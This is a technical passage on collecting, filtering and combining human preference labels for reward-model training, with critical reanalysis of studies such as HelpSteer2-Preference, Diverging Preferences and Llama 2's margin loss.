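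A team can measure fatigue by placing the same test pairs early in the session for some annotators and late for others. If later answers are less accurate or depend more on where the responses appear on the screen, fatigue is a likely cause. Item order has to be random, or a run of hard prompts near the end could look like fatigue. Speed alone is a poor measure of fatigue because annotators also get faster with practice.

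If accuracy falls after, say, forty pairs, the team can end sessions before that point. It can also limit the number of long conversations in a session and pay for time as well as for completed items. If the team hasn't tested whether accuracy falls during a session, random order at least spreads the late, careless judgments across the dataset.

### Instructions that suggest an answer

A label may reflect the wording of the guidelines more than the annotator's own preference. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize following the prompt's instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise tied.

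These instructions are not necessarily a mistake, since a developer may want concise, well-formatted answers and can reasonably say so in the guidelines. The tie-breaking rule also gives annotators a basis for choosing other than screen position. But HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, so a pair that an annotator found equal could enter the data as a slight preference for the shorter response. Someone analyzing the data later might conclude that people like short answers, when the annotators were partly following a rule.

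A team can measure the effect of an instruction by randomly assigning annotators to guidelines with or without it and having both groups judge the same pairs. The team should save the guideline version with each record and mark answers that depended on a tie-breaking rule. In the guidelines' examples, the better response should not always be the longer one or always appear in the same place.

Detailed instructions can also reduce noise. In a small test, Zouhar and colleagues gave translators clearer guidelines, a tutorial, and a color-coded scale with written descriptions. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but the translators took about 11% longer per passage. Because they got all three changes at once, the test doesn't show which ones helped.

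### Answers with no stable preference behind them

All of these tests assume that the annotator has a preference that the screen can distort. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is often false, especially when annotators judge values rather than obvious differences in quality. They cite survey research in which people asked about the same political issue months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

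One classification places annotators' answers on a range from "non-attitudes" to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is an answer given only because the task demands one. A "constructed preference" is formed on the spot and may change with whatever the annotator notices first. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings. The classification treats "measurement artifacts", such as a score from someone who misread the response, as a separate category.

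Four checks help to distinguish these:

- Show the same item again later. Very different answers suggest that the annotator had no opinion.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. A large change suggests a preference formed on the spot.
- Swap the order of the responses. A change suggests careless reading or anchoring.
- Compare answers to different items about the same value. Conflicting answers may mean that the annotator has no settled view.

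An annotator can pass every check and still answer a different question from the one the team meant to ask. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing some annotators about how they understand the criteria.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe one person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, who rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone rated an identical prompt and response from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences.

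These percentages describe only cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Not every difference in the paper's wider count shows instability, either. Of 136 inconsistent pairs with nearly identical prompts, only 44 had the same prompt, response and model. In many of the others, the person may have been rating a different response.

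The tests of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of individual ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, which asked to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7. In the other two pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less because individual changes mostly canceled out. The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent, since one asks to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other asks to "maximize reactor power output", which could sound more like an engineering goal.

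### What removing inconsistent annotators does

Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators, a routine cleaning step, could change what a model learns to treat as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points, but details in the paper's appendix suggest a smaller effect.

The 13.19-point figure is the difference between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. For the majority judgments, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators. Compared with groups drawn from everyone, groups from the more consistent half gave a different majority on 17 prompts, and groups from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper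 doesn't explain how it gets 18.6% from these counts. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, 18.6% matches the two counts added together, and removing the less consistent half changed the labels on just the first 17 prompts, or about 11%.

The filter could also remove legitimate minority views. For each annotator, it divides the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. This doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who rates "How do I clear my search history?" at 5 and "How do I read my partner's messages?" at 95 would look inconsistent on privacy, although both judgments are reasonable. An annotator would look very consistent if they rated every privacy prompt at 90 without considering the details.

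The more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias toward leniency among inconsistent annotators. But people who judge each prompt separately may find some prompts in a theme harmless, which would make their ratings more varied and lower on average. Removing these people would then raise the dataset's harm ratings by excluding a point of view. The researchers found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering is less likely to remove mainly one social group. It could still exclude a point of view, because people with the same background can disagree about harm.

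A safer filter would use exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate is rough. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer is 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points and could come out at 50% by chance. People who are torn on an issue will also change their answers more often, so removing them would make opinion look more settled than it is.

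Before removing anyone, a team should check whether the people it would remove lean in one direction on items they answered consistently. If they do, the team should keep their consistent answers and remove only the unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

### Redesigning the comparison screen

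Better screens could also reduce bias by making relevant differences easier to see. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF, an interface that uses a language model to split each response into factual claims. It places the two lists of claims side by side, links similar ones and fades those less relevant to the prompt. Annotators can open the full text before choosing a response.

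DxHF's list of claims could make a long response less impressive if much of its length is repetition. But the list hides tone, structure and pacing, and the language model that extracts the claims may miss one or misjudge its relevance. The fading also suggests what the annotator should ignore. DxHF therefore seems better suited to factual answers than to stories or emotional support. A fair test would randomly assign annotators to read plain text or claims, using pairs with known errors and pairs that differ only in length.

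Shi also describes an interface for comparing groups of behaviors, such as the movements of a simulated robot. Similar behaviors appear together in a circular chart, and annotators choose between two groups at a time. As with rankings, one mistake can mislabel many pairs, especially if a group contains both good and bad behaviors. The chart displays the annotator's earlier preferences in color, which saves effort but could encourage anchoring. A team could test for this by hiding the colors from a random half of annotators.

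Showing several texts at once had mixed effects in Zouhar and colleagues' study. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between translators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. But individual translators did not become more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by an average of 9.7 points with one translation on the screen and 10.5 with three, a difference within the margin of error.

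### Changing what annotators believe or how they judge

Annotators' choices may also depend on what they think the AI system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, with one car in each pair driving faster and the other more cautiously.

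People who had seen the crash were more likely to prefer cautious driving than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means a random person from the crash group would show more caution than a random person from the safe group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The final groups had 46 people each, out of 259 participants, and the researchers used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This is an important weakness because, if the videos affected confidence as well as preferences, the selection could have changed the size of the effect. The result also may not apply to text. A driving clip prompts people to imagine what the car will do next, while a language model's response is usually complete. The effect seems more likely for AI agents that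 act over many steps, because a plan may be good only if the agent can carry it out.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators typical examples of the system's current behavior, so that their beliefs about it are accurate. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a developer hides failures to get the labels it wants. A team that uses such examples should choose them at random and save them with the dataset.

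A team could also train annotators to follow the preference model that its algorithm assumes. For example, it could teach them to judge driving clips by the quality of each decision and ignore lucky outcomes. This might make the data easier to learn from, but it could also teach people to suppress concerns that the model leaves out. To see what the training changes, the team can have untrained annotators judge some of the same pairs and ask both groups to explain their choices where they disagree.

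## Combining several annotators and flagging doubtful pairs

When several people judge the same pair, a team has to decide what single label, if any, to give it. Many teams also remove pairs that annotators disagree on, which can make a dataset look far more unanimous than its annotators were.

### How HelpSteer2-Preference combines its answers

Wang and colleagues sent each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference to three to five annotators, who used the same −3 to 3 scale as in HelpSteer3. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. They excluded any answer saying that neither response was valid, then combined the rest.

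They combined the answers as they later did for HelpSteer3. They kept the three closest answers, dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average. They also left pairs scored zero out of reward-model training.

| Answers | Three closest | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped for spread |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Rounds to 0, left out |
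| −2, −2, 2 | −2, −2, 2 | 4 | −0.67 | Dropped for spread |
| −3, −2, −2, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −2 | 1 | −2.33 | Kept as −2 |

The first two rows are Wang and colleagues' own examples. The spread rule removed 10% of pairs, and 22% of the rest rounded to 0. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the roughly 10,100 that annotators had judged.

The only kind of split that passes the spread rule rounds to 0, so the training set contains no visible disagreement about direction. Yet in the last row, two of the five annotators strongly preferred the other response.

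Whether the spread rule drops a pair also depends on how many people answered. It can drop a pair when three people split two to one, but it cannot drop a pair with five valid answers, because at least three of them must fall on the same side of the scale and answers on the same side are never more than 2 points apart.

### Why kappa rises when a team removes disagreement

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size:

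```
weighted kappa = 1 − D_observed / D_chance
```

D_observed is the average squared distance between two people's answers to the same pair. D_chance is what that average would be if their answers were unrelated. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.878 after both filtering steps. Wang and colleagues describe the latter value as strong agreement and a sign of reliable data.

But the rules select answers for being close together, so agreement among the selected answers has to rise. To see how much, imagine three annotators who ignore the responses and pick one of the six preferences at random:

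| Stage | Kappa, real annotators | Kappa, random answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the spread rule | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After leaving out zeros | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The last random figure is easy to check. Two answers from the same surviving pair are always on the same side, so their average squared distance is 4/3. Two unrelated answers have an average squared distance of 28/3, and 1 − (4/3)/(28/3) is 0.86. (Software that treats the six options as evenly spaced gives 0.77.)

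The filtered kappa is therefore almost useless for judging the quality of the annotators. The raw kappa of 0.489 is informative because random answers would score 0. The share of pairs kept is of limited use, because even with random answers the spread rule would keep 28% of pairs judged by three people, 67% of those judged by four and all of those judged by five. A dataset's documentation should give the raw kappa first, along with the number of valid answers per pair.

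### How the labels compare with ratings

The combined preferences correlate closely (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings, but they still favor one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. Wang and colleagues call this a consistent preference and conclude that comparisons can record differences too fine for a five-point scale.

The combination rule could produce much of that consistency by itself. Suppose annotators see no difference and choose at random between the two "slightly better" options. Three annotators will all choose the same response 25% of the time. With four, the three closest answers will be identical 62.5% of the time, and with five they always will be. The guidelines' tie-breaking rule, which favored shorter responses, would also make annotators who see no difference agree more often. Some of the 45.5% probably reflects real differences, but showing this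 would require new annotators to judge those pairs again and favor the same responses.

Some annotators' written justifications also suggest that they wanted a tie. About 7.6% of the justifications never state which response is better, and some of these call the two responses equal. Wang and colleagues removed all such justifications from the released text to keep the format uniform.

### Ten reasons for disagreement

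Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, reexamined the individual answers in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each person's preference from the two ratings that person gave. They called a pair diverging if people disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference.

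By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one response while another strongly preferred the alternative. Raw weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

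| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
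| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

More careful reading would not settle the disagreements over two of the prompts. One prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One response is a prose introduction in the role of the server, while the other shows a command prompt ready for input. The second prompt asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long.

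Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. The table supports the weaker claim that most divided pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about. The researchers assigned the causes by examining the pairs, but even when two responses differ greatly in length, an annotator may have chosen carelessly rather than because of length. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories and another 50 to test them. On those 50, agreement among the three researchers who assigned the categories was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

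### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

A reward model should give two responses closer scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The difference averaged 1.57 points when people agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie and 1.22 when they were divided. It rose to 1.34 for the most sharply divided pairs, where people held strong preferences on both sides.

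They also checked whether a small score difference could identify pairs that sharply divided annotators. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual answer instead of the combined label did not help.

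AI judges had a similar problem. The table shows how often a judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, named a winner:

| How people answered | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. That is debatable, because if three of four people prefer a response, naming it the winner correctly predicts the majority preference, and a tie would hide it. But a judge should at least be less certain about a pair that people disagree on than about one they agree on, and this judge's answers showed little sign of that.

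On divided pairs, it also tended to favor compliance. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive, 21 set compliance against refusal, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. In 6 others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost 5 times. A model designed to refuse cautiously or ask clarifying questions would therefore score worse.

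### Learning from the whole set of answers

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to use the vote share as a soft label. If p is the share of annotators who prefer Response 1 and the gap is Response 1's score minus Response 2's, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

```
loss = −[ p · log σ(gap) + (1 − p) · log σ(−gap) ]
```

With three votes out of four, p is 0.75 and the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10. A majority label would set p to 1, so training would keep widening the gap.

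Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training data and label | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
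|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote share | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote share | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Reward models trained on vote shares gave better probabilities on PPE-P than those trained on majority labels, but neither kind was always more accurate. The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning with reward models trained on MultiPref, where a larger reward model scored the responses. When the language model was trained against the majority-label model, its responses soon got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model's errors. This happened less with the vote-share model.

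A vote share still can't separate near-identical responses from ones that split opinion, so some researchers have the reward model predict a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response, where s represents how much people's opinions of it vary:

```
P(y1 preferred to y2) = Φ( (r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²) )
```

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model to reproduce the mix of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences for each pair. Its AUROC for finding divided pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.648. These scores beat those of ordinary reward models, but a model scoring 0.648 still ranks an undivided pair as more divisive than a divided one about a third of the time. Accuracy at predicting preferences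 stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone cannot determine both r and s, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To solve this, they add two labels per response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people would place a response above the low one and 50% above the high one, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

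With these extra labels, RewardBench accuracy for MultiPref rose from 73.2% to between 78.4 and 82.1% for the same kind of model. However, the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models, so the improvement may partly reflect information already in those models. The mathematics is still a reason to ask annotators whether each response is good, acceptable or bad, as well as which one is better.

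A mean and a standard deviation may also describe annotators' opinions poorly. Ratings of 0, 0, 4 and 4 have the same mean as four ratings of 2, but nobody in the first group thinks the response is average. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated HelpSteer2 ratings often form separate clusters, and proposes a reward model that can predict a rating distribution with more than one peak. With only a few ratings per response, some apparent clusters will arise by chance.

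The way a team combines answers can also change the language model's behavior. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used them to train seven language models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

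| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Requiring full agreement among raters gave poor results, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because people disagreed on about 85% of items and the requirement would leave very little to train on. Averaging did better than majority vote, and these two are easier to compare because each gives at most one label per item. But the experiment measured only whether toxicity fell, not whether the models better reflected the range of opinion among the raters.

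Majority voting can also under-represent some social groups, according to research by Prabhakaran and colleagues cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). If a group makes up a fifth of the annotators and usually disagrees with the rest, its views may almost never appear in the majority labels.

### One pair, several labels

Suppose five annotators compare two programs. Response 2 has the clearer layout but crashes when the input is empty. Two annotators run both programs and answer −3. The other three only read them and answer 1.

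| Method | Result | What the label implies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Response 2 wins, 3 to 2 | Response 2 is better |
| Mean of all five | −0.6, which rounds to −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| Vote share | 0.6 for Response 2 | A small reward gap of 0.41 in favor of Response 2 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference's rule | 1, from three identical answers | Response 2 is slightly better, with no disagreement |

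The mean favors the working program because the two strong answers outweigh the three slight ones. It would be the same if the two strong answers came from annotators who carelessly clicked −3. Whatever formula we use, we can't distinguish these cases by the numbers alone, so we need a written reason such as "Response 2 crashes on empty input".

### What to store

A record for this pair could look like this:

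```
pair: 4821             guidelines: version 3

annotator  answer  unsure  shown first  reason
a17        -3      no      Response 2   "R2 crashes on empty input"
a05        -3      no      Response 1   "R2 fails one of my tests"
a22         1      no      Response 1   "R2 is easier to follow"
a31         1      yes     Response 2   "R2, but I didn't run them"
a40         1      no      Response 1   "R2 has a cleaner layout"

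combined label:        0.6 for Response 2
combination rule:      share of valid votes
votes:                 Response 1: 2   Response 2: 3   tie: 0

annotator unsure:      1 of 5
annotators split:      yes
both invalid:          0 of 5
failed quality check:  0 of 5
```

The four flags at the bottom should stay separate because they call for different responses:

| Flag | When to set it | What to do |
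|---|---|---|
| Annotator unsure | Someone marks their choice as a guess or says they can't tell | Ask a better-informed person, or give the answer less weight |
| Annotators split | Each response has at least one valid vote | Read the reasons, correct any error they reveal, and otherwise keep the vote share |
| Both invalid | Someone says neither response is acceptable | Get a better response before using the pair as a good example |
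| Failed quality check | Someone fails a test item, or their reason contradicts their answer | Leave that answer out and combine the rest again |

A single "noisy" flag would group careless clicks with real differences of opinion. If a team then deleted every flagged pair, it would remove many subjective prompts along with the mistakes.

The "unsure" flag lets annotators report that they are guessing, which isn't visible in the votes because five people may all guess the same response. Ghafouri and colleagues say that researchers still lack tools for telling how far an individual answer reflects a real preference. Asking the annotator is an imperfect substitute, because people can be confident without having thought much about the question, but it adds only one checkbox.

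Wang and colleagues' guidelines include a good example of a "both invalid" pair. A user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and the responses give 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. The right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If two of five annotators call both responses invalid and the other three choose 10 p.m., HelpSteer2-Preference's rule discards the two "both invalid" votes and records 10 p.m. as the winner. Storing the number of "both invalid" votes would preserve the evidence that both responses may be wrong.

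The "split" flag should be stored with the vote counts because it becomes more common as more people answer. If 90% of people prefer one response, a group of three will contain a dissenter 27% of the time, and a group of five 41% of the time. With the counts, a later user can set a stricter threshold, such as at least two votes on each side.

Few teams can afford five answers for every pair, but a team can send a random sample of a few hundred pairs to five people each and collect one answer for the rest. If annotators split on about 30% of 300 sampled pairs, the estimated split rate has a standard error of less than 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare types of prompt that differ widely and to decide where extra annotators would be most useful.

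## Training with preference strength

Strength answers affect a trained model only if the loss uses them. The usual Bradley-Terry loss ignores them, so at the same reward gap it pushes the two scores apart equally hard whether the annotator chose "slightly better" or "much better". Developers have tried four main changes: subtracting a margin from the reward gap, multiplying the loss by a weight, softening the label, and predicting the strength answer itself. Each requires assigning a number to each step of the verbal scale, and each fails differently when those numbers don't match what annotators meant.

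### Four changes to the loss

A margin m, a weight w and a soft label p each alter one part of the usual loss:

```
no strength:  −log σ(gap)
margin:       −log σ(gap − m)
weight:       −w · log σ(gap)
soft label:   −p · log σ(gap) − (1 − p) · log σ(−gap)
```

The useful quantity for comparing them is the push, meaning how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. A negative push narrows the gap. Differentiating each loss gives

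```
no strength:  σ(−gap)
margin:       σ(m − gap)
weight:       w · σ(−gap)
soft label:   p − σ(gap)
```

An ordinal model works differently. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random noise, then gives the answer whose range contains the result. "Slightly better" might cover gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, and "much better" everything above 3. Training learns the boundaries together with the rewards. If an answer's range runs from a to b, then

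```
P(answer) = σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap)
loss      = −log P(answer)
push      = σ(a − gap) + σ(b − gap) − 1
```

The strongest answer has no upper boundary, so its loss reduces to −log σ(gap − a), a margin loss with a learned margin a. Weaker answers also have an upper boundary, so their loss pushes the gap toward the midpoint between the two boundaries. The model therefore learns to keep the gap small for slight preferences.

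The table compares the pushes when the current reward gap is 1 and when it is 5:

| Use of strength | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 3 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.7 | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Ordinal, "much better" (above 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Ordinal, "slightly better" (0.5 to 1.5) | 0 | −0.96 |

At a gap of 1, a margin of 3 and a weight of 3 have almost the same effect. At a gap of 5, the margin loss still pushes the gap up about 18 times as hard as the plain loss, while the weighted loss barely pushes it. The soft label of 0.7 pulls the gap down toward 0.85, where the Bradley-Terry probability is 0.7.

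### What each loss assumes about the scale

A margin treats strength answers as amounts of reward. A margin of 3 is enormous if the model's reward gaps rarely exceed 1, but hardly matters if they often reach 20. A margin also breaks the link between gaps and vote shares. Suppose 70% of people prefer Response 1, and everyone on both sides says "much better". The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. With a margin of 3 on every vote, the loss is lowest at 3.29, which corresponds to 96% agreement under the Bradley-Terry formula.

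Wider reward gaps also change reinforcement learning. The best policy depends on reward divided by the KL penalty coefficient β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A team that compares reward models trained with and without a margin should first put their scores on the same scale, or it may mistake the effect of a weaker penalty for a better reward model.

In DPO, the margin depends on β more directly. With β = 0.05, an implied reward gap of 3 requires the log ratio of the two responses' likelihoods to differ by 60 from its value under the reference model. The likelihood ratio itself must then change by a factor of about 10²⁶, but over a response of 365 tokens this is an average change of only 18% per token. The same margin is therefore much harder to reach with short responses than with long ones.

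Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. With plain gradient descent, doubling every weight is the same as doubling the learning rate. As Wang and colleagues point out, a weight of 3 has the same effect as including a pair three times. Weighting can also overturn a majority. In the earlier example of two programs, two annotators strongly preferred the one that worked and three slightly preferred the other. If strong preferences have a weight of 3 and slight ones a weight of 1, the working program gets six of nine points, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.69 in its favor. If all votes count equally, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 in favor of the other program.

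A soft label turns strength into a probability of agreement. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values for four levels, which set target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The strongest target is close to a margin of 3, but training stops at the target, while a margin loss keeps pushing beyond it. (Whitfill and Slocum's squared error on prices also sets a fixed target.)

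An ordinal model doesn't need the spacing to be chosen by hand, but it still gives all annotators the same boundaries. It also needs an extra constraint to keep its scale from growing without limit. Once the model has placed every training pair in the correct range, scaling up all rewards and boundaries by the same factor lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this growth by penalizing large boundaries, so the scale of the rewards depends on the strength of that penalty as well as on the data.

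### Why Meta adopted and then dropped the margin

Meta used margins to train the reward models for Llama 2 and tested two sets of values. The larger margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and the smaller ones were a third of that size. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
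|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin helped most on the clearest pairs, where it added 1.6 points, and did slightly worse than no margin on the least clear ones. On average, both versions gained about half a point. Meta also found that the margin, especially the larger one, split the reward scores into two clusters, and warned that this could affect reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

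For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew, but still collected four levels of preference strength. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta merged "significantly better" and "better" into one label and discarded the two weaker levels, so DPO trained only on the clearer preferences.

Discarding pairs with weak preferences still uses preference strength, since it gives those pairs a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. It requires choosing a cutoff on the scale, but not deciding how many times stronger "significantly better" is than "better". The drawback is that the model never trains on pairs with small differences, which Liu and colleagues criticize as a waste of annotators' work.

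### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. They set both margins and weights to 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They also trained a regression model, which predicts the 0-to-4 helpfulness rating that annotators gave each response, and used it as a second starting point. The scores are from RewardBench:

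| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before further training. Training it further with the plain loss lowered this score slightly, training with a margin left it unchanged, and training with weights raised it by 0.7 points. Extrapolating the change in the model's parameters beyond the point where training stopped raised the best score to 94.1.

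Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the annotations matters more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The results fit that view, since the regression model and the weighted model trained from Llama differ by only 0.3 points. The two plain Bradley-Terry results, which ignore strength, are the lowest in their columns. However, adding margins did not improve the result when training started from Llama.

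The margin and plain losses have equal scores in the first column, but the margin model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. HelpSteer2 contains no unsafe prompts, so it is hard to see why a margin on its preferences should improve safety. Such swings, in addition to the benchmark's sampling error, are a reason to treat a difference of about a point in the overall score with caution.

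The weighted loss could also have helped by reducing the effect of label noise. Slight preferences are more likely to be labeled in the wrong direction, and giving them a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3 reduces their relative influence. If this explains the gain, discarding the slight preferences, as Meta did, might work equally well, but the main comparison doesn't include that alternative.

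When Wang and colleagues used the same three losses for DPO, the results were nearly identical:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| Margin | 41.1 | 52.6 | 8.58 |
| Weighted | 41.0 | 52.9 | 8.74 |

They say that weighted DPO performed best and that this shows modeling strength is important. But the AlpacaEval scores each have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard scores have 95% intervals of nearly 3 points either way. All three versions also scored below the original Llama model's 55.7 on Arena-Hard. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 85.0, so the training method mattered far more here than how DPO used strength.

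The choice of β may explain why the margin made so little difference. The margin version used a β of 0.001, so a reward gap of 3 would require the log ratio to move by 3,000. Training is unlikely to have moved it nearly that far, so most implied reward gaps probably stayed close to 0. At a gap of 0, margins of 1, 2 and 3 give gradient weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The strongest preferences would therefore have had only about 1.3 times the influence of the weakest, compared with 3 times under the weighted loss.

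### Strength as a probability

Liu and colleagues make the clearest theoretical case for soft labels. They assume that annotators' answers, once converted to numbers, average out to the share of the population that prefers a given response. Under this assumption, every scale leads to the same reward model with unlimited data, but a finer scale helps when data is limited because its labels vary less.

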